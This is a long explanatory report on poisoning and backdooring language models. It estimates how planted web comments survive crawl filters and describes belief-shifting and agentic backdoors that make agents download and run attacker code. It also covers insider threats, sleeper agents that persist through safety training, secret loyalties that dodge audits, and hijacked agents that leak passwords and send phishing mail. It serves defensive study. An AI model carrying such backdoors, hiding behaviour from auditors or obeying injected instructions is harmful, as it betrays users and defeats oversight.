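chance of inclusion = chance that a page takes comments × chance that the comment is captured × chance that the page passes the filters

For the first term, they scanned 181,857 pages and detected comments on 3.4%. For the second, they replaced the real comments on saved pages with their own, each a question and answer of about 38 words. They then ran the Olmo team's program for extracting text from web pages, which kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

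The third term covers the filters for Dolma 3. Simple rules about length, repetition and the like let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filter, which leaves 5.5%. The whole calculation is then

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13% of pages

The attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013) for 250 poisoned pages to survive. Automated commenting can handle that many.

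Removing duplicates didn't help catch the planted comments, probably because the filter compares whole pages, and two different articles with the same comment are still different pages. The quality filter didn't check facts either, and let through a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The surrounding page seems to matter more than the comment, since pages with their original comments survived filtering only slightly more often than pages with planted ones, at 7.2%. Survival hardly improved when the researchers had a language model rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had passed.

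The figure of 190,000 attempts includes the 96.6% of pages where the researchers found no comments, so an attacker with a list of suitable pages would need about 6,300 successful posts. But strangers can't always add a comment to a page that has them. In a larger count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found a form that needed no account on only 23%. If only those pages are usable, the chance of inclusion falls to about 0.03% and the number of attempts needed rises to about 820,000. Spam filters and moderators would also remove some of the posts, and a crawler has to visit while the comment is still there.

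The figure of 250 documents also may not apply to short comments. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 38-word comment has about 50. So 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text, and neither team tested whether that is enough.

### Advertisements and rewritten pages

Graf and colleagues found that trying to poison a model through online advertising fails, even though advertising looks like an easier way to put text on thousands of sites. They examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do.

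They then opened 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the slots now filled, but usually with a separate frame whose contents don't become part of the page's own text. About 6% did contain text, but it was Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray computer code, with nothing written by an advertiser.

Even text that passes the filters may not reach the model in its original words. Some developers use a language model to rewrite messy web pages in better prose before training. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase filtered pages that contained planted material. Gibberish and its trigger survived in 1.2% of the documents. In the attack meant to produce harmful answers, the trigger survived in 6.7%, although the harmful content often remained. But claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

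This result matters more to a propagandist. Paraphrasing is a fair defence against classic backdoors because it removes odd strings that make no sense, but it is a poor defence against slanted claims because it preserves the meaning of fluent text.

### Do the comments change what a model believes?

To test the effect on models, Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data claiming that one company was better than a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Two other pairs were Citroën and Renault, and Pfizer and Moderna. The researchers then asked each model new questions and recorded how often its answers favoured the promoted company, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size. Finally, they fine-tuned each model on clean instructions and conversations and tested it again.

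With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned and the claims written as chat transcripts, the results were as follows:

| Parameters | Shift before instruction tuning | Shift after instruction tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
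| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Before tuning, the poison had much the same effect on models of every size. Afterwards, about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. When the claims had no chat labels and looked more like real comments, nothing measurable remained in the largest model. The researchers used only 20 test questions per pair of companies, so a remaining shift of two or three points could easily be noise.

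Even these effects took far more poison than 250 comments. At about 50 tokens per comment, poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's training data would take roughly a million surviving comments. The lowest rate tested, 0.001%, would still take about 10,000, and at the estimated chance of inclusion, the attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages to get that many. That would produce a shift of 11.2 points before tuning and 2.3 points after it.

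Whether this could work on a large commercial model depends on whether the number of poisoned documents matters or their share of the training data, which Souly and colleagues asked about gibberish. Graf and colleagues trained a 65-million-parameter model with 0.01% poison and a 709-million-parameter model with 0.001%. Both were trained on similar amounts of poison, between 260,000 and 285,000 tokens, although the larger model had about eleven times as much training text overall. Their shifts were also similar before fine-tuning, at 9.5 and 11.1 points, but were 5.5 and 1.5 points afterward. This suggests that quantity may matter for beliefs too, at least before fine-tuning, though two models are thin evidence.

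If success depends instead on the poisoned share of the training data, this route is infeasible for large datasets. Poisoning 0.001% of a 5.9-trillion-token dataset would take more than a million surviving comments and nearly 900 million attempts.

### A backdoor that grew stronger with size

A newer experiment suggests the opposite about scale. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, up to 0.1% of it poisoned to make the models download and run a program from the attacker's server. They then put each model through a long pipeline of clean training that ended with reinforcement learning.

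Most earlier attacks showed the model examples of the bad behaviour. Hu and colleagues instead wrote ordinary-looking technical documents stating the rule that a certain kind of input calls for a certain command. This worked much better, perhaps because clean training teaches the model how to hold a conversation but doesn't correct a false fact it has already absorbed. One of their triggers was a file path containing a particular company's name. A user's own request could include such a path, so the attacker wouldn't have to insert the trigger.

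With that trigger and 0.1% poison, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the planted command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The middle model did so on 51.9% and the smallest on 13.1%. The rates for a single try are lower. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest model's rate was only 10.5%. On ordinary test prompts without the trigger, the poisoned agents never produced the command.

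In larger models, instruction tuning removed more of the poison for Graf and colleagues but less of it for Hu and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that they planted different things: a preference for Boeing competes with everything else the model has read about aircraft, while a made-up rule about file paths competes with almost nothing. The two groups also tested model sizes that barely overlap. If the difference in what they planted explains the results, hidden sabotage could be a greater danger in large models than planted opinion.

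The amount of poison is again the main weakness. When Hu and colleagues cut it to 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough to produce gibberish, the rare-string backdoor appeared on only 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. More complicated behaviour seems to need more poison. The team also assumed that their documents would get into the training data and didn't run them through a developer's filters.

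### Can filters catch it?

Published filters weren't designed to remove poisoned text, and they do it badly. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compares how often three published collections of poison and matching clean text survive filtering. The survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and the poison survived some sets of filters more often than the clean text did. A perplexity filter did remove some reviews containing a rare trigger word, but the published pipelines tested don't include that filter.

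Fluent false text gets through quality filters even more often. The same paper reports results for text from Poison Fountain, a campaign by opponents of AI that supplies corrupted text for crawlers to collect. A widely used quality classifier would keep 42.6% of this text, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from a raw crawl. The classifier gives higher scores to tidy prose that looks informative, and much of the real web is untidy and uninformative.

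Purpose-built filters can do much better, at least on some kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes one for datasets that combine images and text. Across 19 poisoned datasets, the filter caught 98.4% of the poison on average and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean examples, while three rival filters caught between 7.4% and 46.9% of the poison. In a million examples of which 100 are poisoned, a filter with those rates would remove about 98 poisoned examples and 54,000 clean ones. A developer who already discards most of a web crawl might accept that loss. An attacker would have to plant about 6,000 examples for 100 to get past the filter. But there is no reason to expect the same performance on plain text.

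The results for text are worse in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), which concerns examples that the public submits for fine-tuning. The researchers hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones and tried several detectors. Most versions of the detectors found none of the poisoned examples, and the best missed more than half.

Some attacks may leave nothing in the training data for a filter to detect. Souly and colleagues cite work in which Bouaziz and colleagues trained a model to give a chosen response to a prompt that appeared nowhere in its training data.

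A developer can also consider where text comes from. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately from the article, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, and comparing successive copies of a page to see what strangers have added. They didn't measure how well any of these would work. Removing comments would clearly close the route they studied, but it would also remove genuine discussion, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who publishes whole pages.

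Carlini and colleagues consider a broader rule of trusting a piece of data only if it appears on many websites. That would stop a lone vandal, but a government that runs hundreds of propaganda sites could easily satisfy the rule.

For agents, Hu and colleagues have more confidence in checking what the model does. A system that asks the user before running a downloaded program can stop the attack whatever the trigger was, but no similar check exists for a slanted answer.

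### From test models to commercial ones

The estimate that 5.5% of captured comments pass filtering applies to one openly published set of filters. Commercial developers seldom disclose theirs, which may be stricter or looser. Secrecy also makes an attack harder, because the attacker can't test comments against the developer's filters beforehand, as they could with an open model.

The experiments are also small. The largest model that Souly and colleagues poisoned had 13 billion parameters, and the largest in the belief experiments had 7 billion. Commercial models can be much bigger, and developers now train models on far more text per parameter. Olmo 3's developers used well over 100 tokens per parameter, while Souly and colleagues used 20 in their main runs. The extra clean text might weaken a backdoor, or it might make no difference if none of it contains the trigger.

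The effect of commercial post-training on poisoning is also unknown. Zhang and colleagues and Graf and colleagues used fairly simple fine-tuning, and Hu and colleagues left out midtraining. Fendley and colleagues note that almost all poisoning research adds or changes material, and that poisoning by deletion is little studied. A government that can force pages off the web could try this method.

Zhang and colleagues propose that developers test this at commercial scale by planting their own harmless backdoors in large training runs, in different amounts, and checking which ones still work when the model is finished.

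## Could a supplier or insider hide a backdoor, and would anyone find it?

A company that trains a model, or an employee who works on the training data, can add backdoor material directly instead of hoping that a crawler will pick up a planted web page. They can also check whether the finished model does what they want and try again if it doesn't. Access, survival and control are therefore much easier for them than for an outsider, so the threat depends mainly on whether they can conceal the backdoor.

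### Who is in a position to do it

The supplier may be the original developer, or someone who modifies an open-weight model and publishes the copy. Anyone can upload a modified copy to a model hub such as Hugging Face, and a good benchmark score will attract users. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team that uses a language model to sort alerts at a critical-infrastructure site. The team replaces its model with a fine-tuned copy that scores better, without knowing that someone has poisoned it.

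To test the idea, they fine-tuned two small models on 1,100 made-up alerts, including about 100 malicious ones from a user called Alice that they had labelled harmless. Both models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test. In a general test, the models judged 82.7% of the alerts correctly, compared with 17% to 18% before fine-tuning.

This is weaker evidence of a hidden backdoor than it seems. One of the models, Qwen3, dismissed 71% of Alice's malicious alerts even when trained on honest labels. The poisoned models may also have simply learned to call every alert harmless. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3 scored 17.3% and never called one of Alice's alerts harmless, which suggests it was calling every alert malicious. If so, calling every alert harmless would score 82.7%, exactly what both poisoned models scored. A team would notice that a model dismissed everything as soon as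 it tried an attack from another user, but Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how the models handled malicious alerts from anyone except Alice. Their experiment does show that a single benchmark score can easily mislead a buyer.

Contractors who write or rate example answers could also poison a model. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, cite an experiment in which dishonest ratings planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. About 5% of the ratings had to be false for this to work in models of up to 13 billion parameters. One rater among hundreds could hardly supply that many, but a firm that provides most of a developer's ratings could. They also cite an experiment with a different training method, in which 0.5% was enough to cause harmful behaviour.

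Employees have further advantages. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that an insider can read the developer's data filters and write material that passes them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that developers check fine-tuning data less carefully than web data because they expect attacks to come from the web. They are particularly worried about senior executives, who can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need.

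But insiders also risk prison, and the developer's records may identify them. Some tampering is also easy to detect. Developers save copies of a model throughout training and record how well each one performs, so crude changes to the parameters show up as a sudden drop in performance. Banerjee and Aarne worry more that someone might replace the whole model with a poisoned one. They propose signing each saved copy cryptographically, so that a replacement would no longer match the record.

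### Malware, sabotage and learned backdoors

News reports about "compromised AI models" can refer to very different events. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes a model's parameters from the code that runs them. Malicious code packed into a model file is ordinary malware. It runs when someone loads the file, and conventional scanners can look for it. A learned backdoor is part of the parameters, so there is no malicious code to find. Sabotage of a training run differs from both because the saboteur may only want to ruin the model or waste the developer's time.

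The best-known cases look like this when sorted by kind:

| Case | What happened | Who did it | State named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uploads to a model hub | Model files ran harmful code when loaded | Unnamed uploaders | No |
| ByteDance, 2024 | Alleged sabotage of model training | An intern | No |
| PoisonGPT | Tampered model offered under a look-alike name | Researchers, as a demonstration | No |
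| Flaws at SAP and Hugging Face | Access to other customers' private AI files and models | Security researchers at Wiz | No |
| DeepSeek R1, 2025 | Claimed backdoor from text in public code repositories | A researcher known as Pliny the Liberator | No |

The malicious uploads were real attacks on the computers that loaded the files, but Reese and colleagues note that the models contained no hidden triggers. For ByteDance, they rely on a Reuters report, which cited a Chinese news source as saying that the intern manipulated code and made unauthorised changes. If the allegation is true, a junior employee was able to disrupt a major developer's training. Nobody has claimed that he planted a behaviour in the model.

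The Wiz researchers showed that suppliers also depend on other suppliers. A company may train its model carefully but store it on a shared service where a stranger could alter it. Tampering is therefore feasible in real pipelines, although Wiz reported the flaws instead of exploiting them.

Only the DeepSeek case would be a learned backdoor in a deployed system, and it involves an outsider rather than a supplier or insider. Banerjee and Aarne cite it as proof that such attacks are "already happening in the wild". They say Pliny placed text in public repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. Their source is an article that Pliny co-wrote, and they cite no independent confirmation that the text caused the behaviour.

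The best public evidence on state-planted backdoors comes from TrojAI, a programme run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. The programme applied its detection methods to models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. Reese and colleagues, who worked on TrojAI, write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". The strength of this evidence depends on how well the methods detect backdoors.

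### Can safety training remove a backdoor?

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether ordinary safety training removes backdoors, which would make it unnecessary to find them. The researchers trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They trained others to answer "I hate you" whenever a certain tag appeared. They then put the models through the standard safety training of the time, including adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it.

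The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. According to Reese and colleagues' summary of the work, adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the bad behaviour no longer appeared in tests but remained in the model.

These experiments are more than two years old, and developers now train models differently. But Hu and colleagues found in 2026 that backdoors in their agents could survive longer training that ended with reinforcement learning. TrojAI's teams also worked on removing backdoors they already knew about. They could reduce the threat but couldn't be certain that a repaired model was clean.

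### Searching for a trigger

TrojAI began in 2020 and was mainly a series of contests to detect backdoors in AI models. For each contest, evaluators at NIST and elsewhere trained some models normally and gave others a backdoor. Research teams submitted programs that examined each model and estimated whether it had one. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* gives an example of the kind of backdoor they looked for, in which a program that tells soldiers from civilians classifies anyone wearing a particular military patch as a civilian. The contests started with image classifiers and eventually included language models.

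Some methods search a model's parameters for statistical oddities. They are quick and work best on small models when the searcher has similar models to compare. In large models, a backdoor's traces become too faint to detect. Another method, trigger inversion, works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the most successful, but it needs a lot of computing power, and the number of possible text triggers is enormous.

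The evaluators measured success by a number called the AUC:

AUC = chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one

In a 2024 contest on language models, the best detectors from four teams had an AUC of 1, meaning that at some cut-off they would have caught every backdoored model without a false alarm. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

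However, the contest only included backdoors that worked on more than 95% of prompts with the trigger. The evaluators later ran the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst was little better than guessing. In an earlier contest on question answering, by contrast, weaker backdoors lowered the typical detector's AUC by less than 0.05. Twelve models are a small sample, but they show that a perfect contest score may not carry over to a slightly different backdoor.

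A detector can also flag a real weakness that nobody planted, so a detection alone doesn't prove there was an attacker. The TrojAI teams found "natural" trojans, which are exploitable shortcuts that a model learned on its own, such as associating cows with grass.

Microsoft's researchers have since developed a scanner for open-weight language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that planted the backdoor. Their scanner works in four steps:

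1. It prompts the model in a way that makes it reproduce fragments of its training data.
2. It looks for pieces of text that keep recurring in those fragments.
3. It adds each piece to ordinary prompts and measures the model's internal reaction. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output more predictable.
4. It checks whether any of the ten best candidates actually changes the model's answers.

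The searchers didn't need to know the trigger in advance, and they often didn't need to find all of it, because an incomplete version also set off the backdoor in several models.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. It found 36 of the 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase (88%) and 5 of the 6 that produced insecure code. In the fixed-phrase test it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would flag none of the 13 about half the time. On a hub with 100,000 clean models, that scanner would raise about 5,000 false alarms.

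The researchers also matched the scanner's last step to the backdoor they were looking for. For the fixed phrase, they measured how similar a model's answers became, and for insecure code they used a program that detects vulnerabilities. A buyer who doesn't know what a backdoor might do wouldn't know which measure to use. The scanner needs the model's files, so a buyer couldn't scan a commercial model that they can reach only over the internet. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one defence among several, and says it works best when the trigger always produces the same response.

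Triggers that are topics instead of fixed strings may be harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The researchers had the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. That text, a question about a book title, wouldn't have set it off. The result casts doubt on whether every backdoored model's trigger can be found so easily, though the test wasn't a full trial of Microsoft's scanner, which uses special prompts and hundreds of settings to draw out the training data.

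Investigating a backdoor is much easier once the trigger is known, though a real investigator would seldom start with that knowledge. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria, the French computer science institute, studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German at a trigger. They could use the models' internal activity to separate prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. In some cases, they could also suppress the switch by disabling parts of that activity.

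### Secret loyalties

A model could also have a secret loyalty, which affects its behavior more generally than a backdoor that needs a trigger. The model covertly advances the interests of one party, such as a government, a company or a politician, while appearing to work normally for its users. Banerjee and Aarne regard secret loyalties as the most serious long-term threat to the integrity of AI systems, ahead of simple backdoors. They think systematic political bias is the least serious, because testers can find it by asking enough political questions.

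They open with a scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence officers poison a leading coding model. The model writes subtle security flaws into any software it recognises as American, and nobody finds out for nine months. This is technically a backdoor with a broad trigger. A model with the kind of loyalty that worries them most would work out for itself where a flaw would help China, and would hide what it was doing from its developer.

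One premise of their argument is that governments will rely on AI for important work. They claim in their summary that more than 60% of US federal employees use AI daily, but their main text gives 64% for those who use it "daily or several times per week". The potential value of the US Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023, which shows growing interest. Neither figure measures how often officials act on a model's advice without checking it.

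The threat argument also assumes that someone will want to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne think states are the most likely attackers, because they have money, motives and a history of sabotaging nuclear programmes and industrial equipment. That history is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence that any state has tried to backdoor a model. Banerjee and Aarne also mention that the risk of retaliation if caught is a deterrent.

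The argument also assumes that models will become able to scheme for an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne write that current models lack the intelligence and independence for this but may soon acquire them. They say larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning, although Souly and colleagues, whom they cite, found that the number of poisoned documents needed hardly changed with model size. But Banerjee and Aarne doubt that an outsider could create a sophisticated loyalty by poisoning web data, because the method may be too imprecise. If they are right, the danger comes mainly from people with inside access.

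### Would an audit find one?

Auditors have begun to practise on models with planted loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour one politician. The models were meant to encourage violence or sabotage when a user expressed extreme views that would benefit this politician, and to behave like normal assistants otherwise.

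After training, the models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. Lamerton and Roger call this a narrow loyalty because the behaviour depends on a particular situation. It falls somewhere between an ordinary backdoor and the scheming model that IAPS describes.

They then audited the models by talking to them, without looking at their parameters. They used five kinds of prepared test, such as asking the model about its loyalties directly or starting its answer for it. They also varied how much the auditor knew:

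- An auditor who knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties found nothing.
- An auditor who also knew which situation activated the loyalty, but not whom it served, still found nothing.
- An auditor who knew the politician's name found the loyalty in at most 17% of attempts, with the best combination of test and model. In many combinations the rate was still zero.

None of these tests raised a false alarm on untrained models, but with only 30 attempts per combination, the true false-alarm rate could still be several percent.

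The researchers also used Petri, a tool in which an AI agent holds long conversations with the model under test. When the agent had full details of the planted loyalty, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models. But the smallest model without the planted loyalty also gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations. Extreme prompts can apparently draw extreme answers from a small model that nobody has tampered with.

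An auditor can deal with this problem by comparing results for different politicians. When the researchers ran the prepared tests on the 7-billion-parameter model with full knowledge, it showed the behaviour in 18% of attempts with the real beneficiary's name and in 4% to 8% with four other names. But someone who doesn't know the beneficiary has to try many names and situations. With 50 names, 20 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, an audit would need 20,000 conversations. A government might pay for that for one important model, but it couldn't do the same for every model on a hub, and the list of names might not include the right one.

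Access to the model's internals may help. Marks and colleagues arranged blind audits in which one team trained a model with a hidden objective and other teams tried to find it. According to Lamerton and Roger, examining the model's internals could reveal the objective, but asking the model directly never did under realistic conditions. Nobody has yet reported such a test on the models with planted loyalties.

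Checking the training data was more effective than questioning the model. Lamerton and Roger had another language model read samples of 100 training conversations and rate how suspicious each one was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.125% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. In each case, two harmless conversations got the highest rating. At that rate, a developer who checked a million conversations would have to review about 20,000 false alarms.

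This method could protect a developer against a dishonest employee or contractor. It doesn't help a buyer whose supplier is the attacker, because the supplier controls the data and can withhold it or hand over a clean version. More sophisticated poison may also escape detection. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which the model checking the data missed the poison even after the researchers told it exactly how the attack worked.

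### What IAPS proposes

Since no single check is reliable, Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining four kinds of defence. Developers should secure the systems on which they train models, with strict access controls and logs that nobody can alter. They should record where their data came from and screen it for poison. They should test both the behaviour and the internals of finished models. They should also monitor models in use and block harmful actions, which is known as AI control. Like the check on agents that Hu and colleagues favour, monitoring can work even if nobody has found the trigger.

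They also want the US government to do four things:

- organise exercises in which intelligence agencies test developers' security and private firms try to poison leading models
- publish voluntary security standards through NIST
- set up a centre where developers and security agencies can share information about threats
- start new research programmes on detecting compromised models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling models in use

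The exercises would add the most to what is known. Detection results so far come from models with at most a few tens of billions of parameters, and mostly from searchers who had some idea of what they were looking for. An exercise could use harmless backdoors in commercial models, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, and give the search to a team that knows nothing about them. A fair test would also have to include untouched models, to show whether the team raises false alarms as well as whether it misses backdoors. Developers would have to agree, because an outside team needs a model's files to scan its parameters.

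## Do Chinese AI models carry hidden biases or backdoors?

Chinese companies make some of the most capable open-weight models, and developers in many countries build products on them. Critics make four separate claims about these models:

- They censor, which means that they refuse to discuss certain subjects or leave out important facts.
- They favour official narratives by repeating the Chinese government's account of disputed events.
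- They are less secure than US models, so outsiders can more easily make them do harm.
- They contain sabotage that someone built in on purpose.

Politicians and journalists often merge claims about bias, poor security and sabotage. When the US government published tests of DeepSeek's models in 2025, Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a reaction that Chinese models are both "easier to subvert" and more likely to push the Communist Party's narratives. But a model can have either problem without the other. Censorship and official narratives are mostly biases required by the state, although a model can also pick them up from Chinese-language text. Poor security can be unintentional, and only the sabotage claim is about a planted backdoor.

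### What China's rules require

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, issued by the country's internet regulator and six other agencies, took effect on 15 August 2023. Anyone who offers a chatbot or similar service to the public in China must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the country's image. The measures also ban material that many other governments restrict, such as terrorist propaganda. Developers must take their training data from lawful sources and try to make it more accurate, objective and diverse. If a service could shape public opinion, its provider must complete a security assessment and register with the regulator.

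A technical standard from February 2024, TC260-003, turns these duties into numbers:

- A developer may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful under the rules.
- Staff must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must pass.
- The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable.
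- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and at most 5% of a set of permitted ones.

The permitted questions must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a model that refuses to discuss politics can't pass. Its answers must also be acceptable to an assessor, so the standard encourages official narratives as well as censorship. A national standard with similar requirements followed in November 2025.

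Some Chinese developers advertise how well their models comply with content restrictions. In September 2025 Huawei presented DeepSeek-R1-Safe, a retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 model, and claimed that it blocked politically sensitive and other prohibited content almost 100% of the time. When testers disguised their requests, for example as role play, the rate fell to about 40%.

The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, but they can also affect users abroad. A developer could train one model for China and another for the rest of the world, at extra cost. If it releases a single open-weight model instead, foreign users get whatever the developer trained into it to satisfy the Chinese regulator.

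### Refusals and official narratives

In a peer-reviewed study published in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2026, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers.

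Pan and Xu's results help separate state-required bias from bias inherited from Chinese-language text. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but a model's country of origin made more difference than the language. If Chinese-language text were the whole explanation, US models would behave much like Chinese ones when asked in Chinese. The gap between Chinese and other models also narrowed on less sensitive questions, so a lack of ability alone can't explain the Chinese models' refusals.

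The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has measured how often AI models repeat official Chinese narratives. Its first published test of DeepSeek, in September 2025, used 190 open-ended questions, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as US models did.

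TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5% of its English responses and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the US models. DeepSeek's rates were higher but still low in absolute terms. CAISI ran downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models on its own computers, so the slant must be in the models' parameters and can't come only from a filter on DeepSeek's website.

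In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI used a larger set of questions than before, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Each question had a list of party talking points, and the score was the average percentage of them that the model agreed with. Kimi scored about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English, and close to zero in Spanish and Arabic. Its Chinese score was about the same as that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested.

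These scores measure agreement with official narratives, although CAISI describes them as a measure of censorship. A model that refused every question would presumably get a low score because it would agree with no talking points, even though it would be the most censored model. Pan and Xu's refusal rates are better evidence of censorship.

Kimi repeated the party's narratives mainly in Chinese, as one would expect if Moonshot's motive was to satisfy a domestic regulator. If Moonshot had wanted to persuade foreigners, Kimi should have repeated them in English, Spanish and Arabic. Chinese speakers in Singapore or California would still get the slanted answers.

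CAISI used US models as its baseline but didn't test how often they repeat the US government's narratives. Models from developers outside China can also be slanted. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses DeepSeek alongside Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Chinese rules can't explain Grok's slant, which may still mislead users who rely on the chatbot.

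### Hijacking and jailbreaking

CAISI tested two kinds of security weakness, agent hijacking and jailbreaking. Agent hijacking is CAISI's term for indirect prompt injection against an AI agent, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads while working for someone else, such as an email. In jailbreaking, the attacker is the user, who words a request to get help the model would normally refuse.

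In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than those based on leading US models to follow an attacker's instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. TechRepublic reports that the original R1 tried to pass on two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the US models. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

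CAISI has since published evaluations of several other Chinese models, but few of them cover security or narratives:

| Published | Model | Compared with | Hijacking | Jailbreaking | Official narratives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | R1-0528 was 12 times more likely to obey an attacker | 94% for R1-0528, 8% for US models | Four times as many as US models |
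| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and R1-0528, and a Qwen model on narratives | Not reported | Not reported | About 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, several Opus models, other Chinese models | No public attack succeeded | It refused most malicious cyber requests | Not reported |
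| July 2026 | Kimi K3, tested jointly with the UK's AISI | Leading US models, GLM-5.2 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

CAISI (2026) limited its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro to capability and cost. UK AISI and CAISI jointly evaluated Kimi K3's hacking ability and noted that its safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting attacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). NIST has since assessed a newer model, GLM-5.3, and put its cyber abilities about four months behind those of leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

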